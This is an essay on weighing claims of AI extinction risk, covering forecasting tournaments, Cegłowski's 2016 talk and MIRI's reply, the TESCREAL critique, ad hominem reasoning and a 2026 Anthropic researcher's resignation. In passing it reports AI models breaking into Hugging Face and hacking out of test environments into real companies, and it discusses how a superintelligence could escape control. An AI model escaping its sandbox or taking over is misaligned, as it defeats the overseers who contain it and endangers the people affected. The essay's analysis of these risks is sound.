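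A good short-range forecaster usually starts with how often something has happened before and adjusts from there. This works for elections, and it worked for asteroids in the tournament. But there is no record of any species building a machine more intelligent than itself, so a forecaster must choose a comparison, and that choice largely determines the answer, as it did with past false alarms. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, recalled that many of his colleagues saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Using those disappointments as a base rate was reasonable in 2022, but it made their forecasts about the Olympiad badly wrong.

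Forecasters also improve by finding out when they were wrong. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject poorly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-range substitutes for long-range outcomes are hard to find. Forecasting very small probabilities is especially hard to practice. If some people give an event a one-in-a-million chance and others one in a billion, it will almost certainly not happen, and nobody will learn who was closer.

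The same project surveyed the members of the public whose estimates fell so far when they saw comparisons with risks such as lightning. Before seeing the comparisons, they had put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. When the researchers removed the lowest comparison from the list, several people chose the new lowest number. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so their estimates might shift less, but Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet tested this on them or on the experts.

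### A general record against none

Someone who has to choose whom to believe can fairly reply that an imperfect record is better than none. Forecasting skill does seem to transfer to questions about AI to some extent. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 AI questions, so they kept most of their advantage on a subject where many of the forecasters were presumably not experts.

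Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. By Alexander's count in 2023, the 2016 group had been too early about as often as too late. The 2022 group did very badly. Nine milestones arrived sooner than it expected, and ChatGPT met five of them three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would need years to do some things it had already done. A researcher's publications are therefore not obviously a better guide to extinction risk than a superforecaster's record on elections, which may itself be a weak one.

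But this reply is a reason to trust good forecasters in general, and they do not all agree with the tournament's superforecasters. Metaculus, which gives more weight to people who have been right before, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% in the summer of 2022, about three times the superforecasters' 2.13%. A year later its estimate had risen to 15%. Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about AI catastrophe, so its higher estimates may reflect who joins more than how well they forecast.

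### Why experts might worry more

Experts may also have chosen their field because they already feared AI. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to study the subject, while someone who finds the idea absurd will probably study something else. The experts' agreement would then partly reflect who entered the field, and would be weaker evidence than agreement among people who started out neutral.

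The tournament's experts give some reason to suspect this. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, among whom concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. If the experts had become worried purely by learning about AI, it is not clear why they should also be more worried about nuclear weapons. (Karger offers an innocent explanation: someone might think that AI will make the other risks worse.)

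*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried. The paper treats this as a knowledge gap that affects how people assess the risk. As with the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, worried people could equally have read more about the subject because they were worried. Finding out whether the worry or the reading came first would require following people over time.

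Selection affected the superforecasters too. Three of them told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most worried experts may also have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend months on a tournament. It is also unclear how expert the experts were. McCluskey saw only a fraction of the participants, but he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with.

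Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, found the results awkward because people with good records and people with relevant knowledge had both given far lower estimates. He lowered his own to between 20% and 25%. He didn't go lower mainly because of McCluskey's account of the arguments, which Alexander thought were bad ones he had heard before. If he judged the arguments correctly, that is a legitimate reason to discount testimony, though it depends on one participant's report of a few conversations. He also joked that by refusing to be swayed he was following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had refused to be swayed by each other.

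A reader doesn't always need to choose between the groups. Karger advises running a decision with both groups' numbers to see whether it changes. The choice mattered a great deal for the economist Matt Clancy, who used the tournament's forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) to study whether faster science is worth its dangers. His results depended heavily on which group he believed. But when the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent the various disasters, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

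## Judging a camp by its beliefs and way of life

In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, which is a fair reason to ask how they came to worry about AI. Some critics go much further and doubt the warnings about AI because, they say, the people who give them are a subculture with strange beliefs and the habits of a religion. Few of these critics explain why that should be a reason for doubt, but Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, did in 2016.

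### Visitors in funny robes

Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", is the text of a talk that Cegłowski gave in Zagreb on October 29, 2016. He was answering the book *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom argues that a machine much smarter than people could destroy them. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk again in June 2026.

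Cegłowski begins by admitting that he is very easy to persuade. In his twenties he used to drive home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and sometimes pulled over because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. Scott Alexander had noticed the same thing about himself after reading several crackpot histories of the ancient world. Each one convinced him, even though they contradicted each other. He called the caution he learned from this "epistemic learned helplessness".

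Cegłowski then imagines that some people in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years. You question them for an hour and can't find a flaw in their case. If you consider only their arguments, which he calls taking the inside view, you should believe them. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they belong to a cult. He thinks you should trust the outside view.

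He has a good point. Suppose that on an unfamiliar subject someone finds 90% of sound arguments convincing, and also 80% of unsound ones (the numbers are invented). Being convinced by an argument then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so it is hardly evidence that the argument is sound. He can judge the visitors' behavior much better than their astronomy. For a listener like this, an argument works almost like testimony, so it makes sense to ask what sort of person is giving it.

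But this defense applies to Cegłowski's talk as well. He is funny and persuasive, and a listener who can't tell whether Bostrom's premises are sound probably can't tell whether Cegłowski's objections are either. If the listener ignores both, he keeps the probability he started with. For the UFO, that is close to zero, so he can safely dismiss the claim. For AI, it is much higher if he knows that half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar.

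### The direct arguments

Cegłowski also gives eleven objections to Bostrom that don't depend on what believers are like. One is that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded his cat to get into a carrier, so a huge advantage in intelligence does not guarantee control. Another is that a brilliant machine might not be ambitious, since the smartest person Cegłowski had met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. He also argues that people can't build a secure webcam, so they shouldn't expect to write flawless values into a machine at the first attempt.

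*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, answers all eleven. MIRI argues that a program with an internet connection could hire somebody to catch the cat, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals effectively and none to build one that only plays video games. It largely accepts the point about webcams but sees it as a reason for alarm, because if people build complicated things badly, they are likely to build superintelligence badly too.

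Some of Cegłowski's other objections are weaker now. He thought a disembodied AI would have to get what it wanted by talking to people, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without persuading anyone. He also thought AI was succeeding through huge amounts of data and fairly simple networks, which contained nothing a machine could keep redesigning. Claude now writes most of the code at the company that builds it, but under human direction, which is still some way from the runaway process Bostrom described. Cegłowski's doubt that a complex mind would have a simple goal is harder to settle. MIRI replies that a corporation can have an elaborate organization and still aim only at profit.

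### What believing does to the believers

The rest of the talk is about the believers themselves. Cegłowski asks, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" He answers that it makes people grandiose, because nothing else seems to matter once trillions of future lives are at stake. He says it also brings in other odd beliefs, such as immortality and the idea that we live in a computer simulation. He calls the result "Religion 2.0", which lets atheists have the comforts of faith by imagining that they will build God themselves. He also accuses believers of imitating the scheming machine they fear, and his favorite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator.

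Much of this could be true even if AI is extremely dangerous. When Cegłowski writes that people who trust long chains of abstract reasoning are "the wrong people to be running a culture", he is objecting to their influence. Many alarmists would agree with him about Altman.

If the claim that superintelligence is dangerous logically implied one of the camp's odd beliefs, and that belief were absurd, that would be a good reason to reject the claim. But MIRI points out that beliefs can go together without depending on each other. Someone can worry about AI while thinking that settling other galaxies would be a waste, or that microscopic robots are impossible.

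Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on April 1, 2017, with *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk*, a parody of the Catholic essayist. Cegłowski had written that something "unpleasant" about alarmism as a cultural phenomenon should make people hesitate to take it seriously. Alexander's Chesterton remarks that Jeremiah's neighbors no doubt felt the same when he prophesied the fall of Jerusalem. Although funny, the comparison is a weak argument because many unpleasant prophets were wrong.

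His answer to the comparison between superintelligence and a genie is better. He writes that it is reasonable to doubt that the Wright brothers will fly because Leonardo da Vinci couldn't, but madness to doubt it because Daedalus could. Leonardo's failure is evidence that flying is difficult, while the myth of Daedalus is only evidence that people have long imagined it. Likewise, the resemblance between an AI and a god helps explain why the idea grips people, but it is little evidence of what engineers can build.

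Alexander also disputes Cegłowski's suggestion that believers neglect problems like malaria. He replies that Bill Gates, who had expressed concern about AI, had given two billion pounds to fight malaria, and that Holden Karnofsky, another believer, had founded an organization that moved sixty million pounds to the same cause. These examples refute the claim that believers can't care about the poor, but Alexander picked them, so they don't establish how generous the typical believer is. He also offered to eat his hat if the hardest-headed critic had given as much to fight malaria as one doctor he knew, evidently himself. The next day he added a note that Cegłowski does give to charity.

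### Strange people who were right

A good test of Cegłowski's rule is whether someone who followed it in the past would have turned away people who were right.

Benjamin Lay was a Quaker who lived in a cave near Philadelphia and refused to wear anything made from animals or by slaves. In 1738, at a meeting of Quakers who still tolerated slaveholding, he ran a sword through a hollow book filled with red juice and splashed the people around him. The Quakers disowned him, but he was right about slavery. In the 1940s, Jack Parsons, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, led an occult lodge with rituals like those of Cegłowski's visitors, but his work on solid rocket fuel was sound.

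Anyone who dismissed Heaven's Gate for its strangeness, however, would have been right. In March 1997, 39 members of the group, dressed in matching clothes, killed themselves because they expected a spacecraft to collect them. To know how reliable strangeness is as a warning sign, one would have to estimate how much more common it is among groups that are wrong than among groups that are right.

Suppose that, among groups making enormous claims that few others accept, 90% of those that are wrong look strange, and 60% of those that are right do too. These numbers are invented, but the second should be fairly high. Someone who sincerely thinks that everyone may die within ten years will probably change jobs, friends and plans, and it would be odd if he didn't. The likelihood ratio is then

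```
P(looks strange, if right) / P(looks strange, if wrong)  =  0.60 / 0.90  ≈  0.67
```

and a reader who started at 20% goes down to about 14%. That is a real discount, but it isn't enough to dismiss the claim.

The robes in Cegłowski's story matter less than the isolation and the speaking in unison. People who live apart from everyone else and speak in unison may never hear an objection or dare to make one, so the agreement of a hundred of them is no better evidence than their leader's opinion alone. Alarmists don't fit this description very well. They publicly disagree about how likely disaster is and about whether Anthropic should exist, though many of them read the same writers and go to the same parties.

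MIRI adds that if appearances count, the respectable ones must count too, and lists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, as people who took the subject seriously. It also imagines the agronomist Norman Borlaug predicting that his work would save a billion lives. Nearly anyone else who said this would have been wrong, so a listener who judged only by how such claims usually turn out would have rejected him too. This is a reasonable mistake if checking takes little effort and somebody else will do it. Cegłowski's rule is therefore fine for deciding whether to join a group, but if everyone used it to decide whether a warning deserves investigation, nobody would investigate the rare warning that was right.

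### When a personal attack is relevant

An abusive ad hominem, the crudest kind, rejects what a speaker said by insulting him. Cegłowski does a little of this when he calls believers "AI weenies". MIRI points out that you can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 just as easily as one who says that it is 5, so the mockery can't help anyone tell which clown is right.

But personal attacks can be reasonable, as the philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998). He suggested asking whether the accusation is true, whether the person's character is relevant to this kind of discussion, and whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the person's word should carry less weight. A lawyer who shows that a witness has lied under oath has a good answer to all three questions. David Hitchcock, another philosopher, has argued that there is no distinct ad hominem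 fallacy. In his view, attacking someone's trustworthiness is legitimate when an audience relies on that person's word, and otherwise the attack is simply irrelevant.

The opening of Cegłowski's talk is quite careful by Walton's standard. He says the look of the movement should make people hesitate, but he doesn't claim it makes the movement wrong. His later claims about sociopathic behavior have less support because they rest on his impressions of a few prominent people.

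### The TESCREAL bundle

In April 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in *First Monday* to explain why building AGI had become a leading goal in AI. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that they kept encountering a cluster of overlapping ideologies that was unmanageable to write about. The acronym TESCREAL lists these ideologies in roughly the order in which they appeared. The definitions here are adapted from Brennan's critical essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*.

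| Ideology | What its followers believe or do |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live far longer |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and become, or create, new kinds of minds |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Much the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | A community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better |
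| Effective altruism | A community that uses evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important things in ethics |

Gebru and Torres trace this family to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling heredity. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes their distinction between two waves of eugenics. In the first, in the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to control who had children, often by force. The second began late in the century and relied on new technology such as genetic engineering. The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics to the bundle. He popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Ben Goertzel, another figure in the history, helped to popularize the term AGI and also wrote a cosmist manifesto.

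In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists survive in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. This argument about testing doesn't depend on the history, and it deserves a direct answer. Evaluators can test a general model for particular dangers, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with hacking, but these tests never cover everything the model might do.

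Brennan thinks the label is most useful for making hidden assumptions visible. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks stopping it would kill people. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would strike a medieval peasant more than their disagreements would. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres also regards the two sides as a family.

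The main criticism is that Torres writes as though anyone who holds one of these views holds all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism, and some mainly fund malaria nets. Globaia, which publishes a guide based on the paper, warns readers that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025) starts from *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, an essay by the futurists James Hughes and Eli Sennesh. They object that the label hides the progressive wing of each philosophy. Their talk of conspiracy seems too strong, though, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom do fit most of the seven descriptions, and a critic can point out that overlap without alleging a conspiracy.

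### Where an idea came from

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but other chemists tested this one in the laboratory and it held up. Guilt by association is the related mistake of rejecting a claim because disreputable people also believe it.

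Statistics is more closely connected to eugenics than AGI is. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the idea of correlation, and his follower Karl Pearson, who later held a chair of eugenics in London, gave it its standard formula. Both used statistics to promote their views on heredity. People still use correlation, including to work out how much evidence a hundred similar headlines provide, because anyone can check that the mathematics is right. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, an early Russian cosmist who wanted humanity to perfect itself and settle space, published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, and it is still correct.

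The origin of an idea matters when people rely on trust instead of checking, or when a fault has survived into the present. Suppose a company trained its AI to do well on an intelligence test that eugenicists had designed to make some groups look inferior. The test's history would be a good reason to inspect it, and the inspection could find the fault. Gebru and Torres's strongest claim is that present systems discriminate, because others can verify it. But historical links to eugenics, such as Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society, are not evidence about whether people could control a superhuman machine.

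In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) answered the skeptic Michael Shermer on the merits and called his argument "a jumble of misconstrued ideas". Torres, then a longtermist, later came to see longtermism as dangerous. A former insider's testimony about the people in a movement is worth hearing, but Torres's later distrust of the people who make the 2017 arguments doesn't make those arguments any better or worse.

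Torres still warns of catastrophe. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, as Yudkowsky does. So one of the best-known critics of the alarmists' ideology also expects a catastrophe if technology continues on its current course, and reached much the same policy from very different values.

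### Explaining a mistake before finding one

In the 1940s C. S. Lewis invented a five-year-old boy named Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponent is wrong and explain what led him to the error. Lewis called this Bulverism, and insisted that one must show that a man is wrong before explaining how he came to be wrong.

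Boing Boing's *AI Alarmism* (2016), which praised Cegłowski's talk, suggests that AI alarm comforts aging technologists. If they no longer understand their field, they can believe that it has passed beyond human comprehension instead of admitting that they are out of date. Some of them may feel this, but it is just as easy to say that skeptics take comfort in believing that there is no danger, or that their skills will keep their value. Such a story can be told about any belief, true or false, so the story alone is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is about 1).

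People judge skeptics this way too. Kumar and colleagues may be right that some skeptics fear for their income and status, but this explanation is useful only after a reader has established that their arguments are weak. The fear could even make a skeptic better informed, since a translator whose living depends on the limits of machine translation has a strong reason to study them closely.

Effective altruists have also used the argument about origins against their critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century, including those about postmillennialism, the Christian belief that a golden age will come before Christ returns. If a view's origins could refute it, both sides would be wrong, one because of an origin in eugenics and the other because of an origin in theology.

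Another problem with calling a view religious is that people disagree about what follows. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, published in a Catholic magazine, Sammons (2026) writes that the movement is a new religion that apes Catholicism. A Catholic who says this objects that it is the wrong religion, whereas Cegłowski objects to its being a religion at all. MIRI replies that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that one has to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart.

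### The worst member

Any large movement includes people who behave terribly. In April 2026, according to RNS, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and the attack raised tensions between alarmists and accelerationists. Discussing the threats that Torres has received, Brennan argues that if one person in ten thousand thinks death threats are acceptable, every critic of a big movement will get some, and it would be unfair to blame the other 9,999.

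The chance that a group contains at least one such person depends heavily on its size. If each member independently has a probability p of being one, a group of n members has at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000:

```
n = 100:        about 1%
n = 10,000:     about 63%
n = 100,000:    more than 99.99%
```

A camp of 100,000 is almost certain to contain someone violent, even if its members are as peaceful as everybody else. For the same reason, the worst member of a larger camp will usually be worse, so comparing the worst members of two camps mostly compares their sizes. A critic would need to show that the camp's rate of violence is unusually high, or that its leaders or doctrines encourage violence. Brennan writes that no important thinker in these movements supports harassment.

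Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, is a harder case. Brennan notes that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. But Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's most celebrated members, and in a March 2022 interview he had said he would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. One can reasonably ask whether a philosophy that tells people to maximize expected good encouraged him to take wild risks. The answer would matter to anyone thinking of giving an effective altruist control of a great deal of money, but it would have very little bearing on whether AI could escape control.

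Rationalists have had a similar problem. Aaronson writes in *Book Review* that misogynists who posted on rationalist forums helped lead outsiders to mistake the whole community for fascists, although many rationalists favor open borders and large amounts of foreign aid.

### Accelerationists and the uses of power

Critics often say that accelerationists don't care whether humanity survives. In April 2023 Elon Musk told a television interviewer that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had once called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over future machines. Musk was a business rival of Page's, but the physicist Max Tegmark had already described hearing the same argument at a party. In 2022 the founders of effective accelerationism, the most radical branch of the camp, wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life.

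The charge fits those people to some extent, but it doesn't fit accelerationists who want AI sooner because it might cure diseases. Andreessen makes that case in his manifesto of October 2023, but then makes the same kind of charge against his opponents by calling preventable deaths from delay a form of murder. An alarmist who fears that AI will kill everyone is not indifferent to death. The two sides disagree about which course would kill more people, and neither can settle this by accusing the other of not caring.

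Values matter much more when someone is asking for power. Page's opinion of machines isn't evidence of what they will be able to do, but he would accept humanity's replacement, and a voter could reasonably refuse to let him decide how much risk to take with humanity. TIME reports that Gebru and Torres are also concerned about what these ideologies predispose followers to tolerate. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres asks what could be "off the table" if the end is paradise. Brennan answers that longtermist philosophers mostly treat conclusions like this as paradoxes to escape, and that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people. Torres and Brennan disagree about how followers of these ideologies behave, and evidence of that behavior can settle the disagreement.

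Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* attacks Yudkowsky for endorsing military strikes on data centers, even at the risk of nuclear war. He is a leader of his camp and published the proposal himself, so critics aren't judging it by an obscure member. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce an international treaty, and that a moratorium like the one Torres wants would also need enforcement. Someone could think Yudkowsky is right about the danger and still not want him to have any control over nuclear weapons.

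Maréchal (2026) asks in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* why society is betting its economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs", and cites the promises of AGI that Musk's company SpaceX used to sell its shares in June 2026. This is a good question about who gets to make that bet. But Maréchal makes the beliefs easier to dismiss by describing AGI as omniscient and omnipotent. The usual argument for danger requires only a system that is better than people at achieving its goals. Investors who decide that Musk's faith is cult-like have learned something about him, but they would still have to examine his company's models to find out what those can do.

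## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the question of who is paying

The people who can examine an AI company's unreleased models mostly work for that company, and many own shares in it. Outsiders therefore tend to listen when one of them leaves and speaks freely. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were endangering everyone. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and strangers were soon arguing about his politics, his seniority, his shares and who was booking his interviews.

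### What he wrote and who agreed

Coxon spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no "marketing stunt".

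Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under, not fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

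Coxon mainly disclosed what his colleagues thought, and had no hidden misconduct to report. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. The headline calls him a whistleblower, which suggests he disclosed more than this.

Two of those colleagues confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (getting AI systems to reliably do what people want), replied that Coxon was correct. In the same reply, he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Stanciuc puts this more strongly, saying that the company is not on a path to finding a plan. Hubinger's estimate also covers the years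 to 2036, while Coxon had written about the end of this decade.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees worry more than junior ones. In his view, commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will get ahead keep the companies going. He added that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. Readers could check this last claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced such incidents during the summer.

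### What people said about him

The political accusation was that Coxon was a Democratic operative. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, traces it to a social media thread that offered no real evidence, and sees it as part of an attempt, apparently by people on the right, to assassinate Coxon's character. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning and promised a bill to pause AI development, but his support doesn't show that he had anything to do with Coxon's post. Even if Coxon had campaigned for Democrats, that would not explain why Hubinger and Marks agreed with him.

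Others described him as an entry-level employee. Marcus calls this absurd, since Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus also mentions false claims about how long Coxon had been at Anthropic, which he thinks may have come from an inaccurate AI-written profile. Coxon told Mills that he had been there for four months. That is a fair reason to give his account of Anthropic less weight than his account of OpenAI. But the colleagues who backed him up were both at Anthropic, so they confirmed the part of his account that he had the least experience to support.

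The accusation about publicity is more serious because it concerns his honesty. On September 24 the online publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety advocates as clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted he was not working with any outside organization. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, copied the announcement to the forum Free Republic. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources, including one who it said had direct knowledge. That source claimed DEY. had booked the alarmist Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

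If that is right, the firm knew about the resignation beforehand. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* notes that a Wall Street Journal exclusive ran alongside the post, which is a separate sign of planning. But the exclusive proves only that one newspaper had notice, and Coxon could have arranged that himself with a phone call.

Using a publicist is hardly evidence of anything, since a sincere man with 100 million readers would want help with the calls as much as an insincere one. Denying it falsely would be different, and would be a reason to trust Coxon less wherever nobody else confirms what he says. How much less depends on when he made the denial and what he meant by it. He may have written his posts alone and accepted help when the requests piled up. Pirate Wires went further than its evidence when it said the public should know who is "behind"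 the debate he started, because booking a guest on television is not the same as supplying his opinions. (Its founder, Mike Solana, has worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. This is a conflict of interest too, and it is equally unhelpful for finding out whether DEY. made the bookings.)

### Two claims in the same post

In his post, Coxon claims that many people at the labs think AI could kill everyone, and that it in fact could. He can testify to the first claim, so a listener has to ask whether he was in a position to know, whether he is honest and what he had to gain. He can support the second claim only with reasons, and his biography doesn't make those reasons stronger or weaker.

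Marcus keeps the two apart better than almost anyone else who wrote about the affair. He defends Coxon as a witness, saying that after three years at the two companies Coxon can describe what is common, though presumably not universal, thinking there. He also finds it terrifying that people keep building something they consider so dangerous. But he rejects the conclusion, arguing that technical skill does not make someone an expert on how the world works. Even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he says, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every human, and he has never seen an alarmist do this well. He thinks alarmists know very little about how wars are fought.

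That argument would be just as good or bad if Coxon had never resigned. Alarmists usually reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. This is a reasonable answer about who would win, but it doesn't show that everyone would die, since the winner of a war rarely kills everybody on the other side. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger against "everyone dies" than against a permanent loss of control. His headline also denies something slightly different from what Coxon had written. AI may well not kill all humans by 2030, but the people who build it could still be right that it might.

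Colleagues' beliefs are some evidence about whether the danger is real, because they may have good reasons for them. But the evidence weakens at each step from Coxon to his colleagues to the machines. Suppose, to use these invented numbers, that fear of extinction has an 80% chance of being common at the labs if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that Coxon has a 90% chance of reporting such a fear if it is common and a 20% chance if it isn't.

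```
P(Coxon's report, if the danger is real)   =  0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2  =  0.76
P(Coxon's report, if it is not)            =  0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2  =  0.48
likelihood ratio                           =  0.76 / 0.48            ≈  1.6
```

A reader who began at 20% goes up to about 28%. If Coxon were a perfect witness, the ratio would be 0.8/0.4, or 2, and the reader would reach 33%. If he would have said the same thing whatever his colleagues thought, the reader would stay at 20%. On these numbers, evidence about his character can only move the reader within the range from 20% to 33%. In practice it should move the reader much less, because Hubinger and Marks have described their own beliefs and, as Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already called in July for tools to slow down automated AI development.

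### When speaking costs money

Coxon told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (became his to keep), so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Coxon was likely giving up millions of dollars. That is plausible, since Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But Mills gives no figure, and the account of what Coxon gave up comes from Coxon himself. He still holds shares in OpenAI.

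American courts normally exclude what an absent person said outside court, but they can admit a statement like this if it went so strongly against the speaker's financial interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The potential loss is evidence that the speaker believed what he said, but however large the loss, he can still be mistaken, as when a man admits to a debt he doesn't owe.

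The likelihood ratio explains why cost matters. Compare the chance that a worried researcher would resign in public with the chance that an unworried one would pretend to be worried and do the same (these numbers are also invented):

| | Worried researcher | Unworried researcher | Likelihood ratio for sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking out costs nothing | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Speaking out costs a fortune | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |

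The cost discourages both kinds of people, so both probabilities fall. But the worried researcher has a much stronger reason to give up the money, so the pretender's probability should fall further. If the cost discouraged both equally, the ratio would remain at 2 and the sacrifice would add no evidence. That might happen if the pretender values fame more than shares, or expects a comfortable career as a campaigner. Stanciuc reports that Coxon was leaving the industry, which doesn't rule out either possibility.

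Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so what they stand to lose by speaking depends on how their words affect the company. If talk of extinction makes Anthropic's products look powerful, then "AI could kill all humans" may help sell them. It is harder to see how a company could benefit from "we do not yet have a plan", so that admission is better evidence of what Hubinger thinks than the more alarming claim before it. A warning about extinction in the documents Anthropic must file before it sells shares would likewise be weak evidence of what its executives believe. Investors can sue over omitted risks, so the company's lawyers have good reason to list everything.

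### How much a conflict of interest should count

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Ralph Barnes and colleagues tested how accusations of this kind affect an audience. In two experiments, 439 college students and 199 other adults rated their attitudes toward a series of scientific claims. Some claims came with an attack on the evidence, some with an attack on the scientist, and some with both. An allegation that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered people's confidence about as much as an attack on the evidence or an allegation of fraud did. Accusing the scientist of sloppiness or a poor education had little effect.

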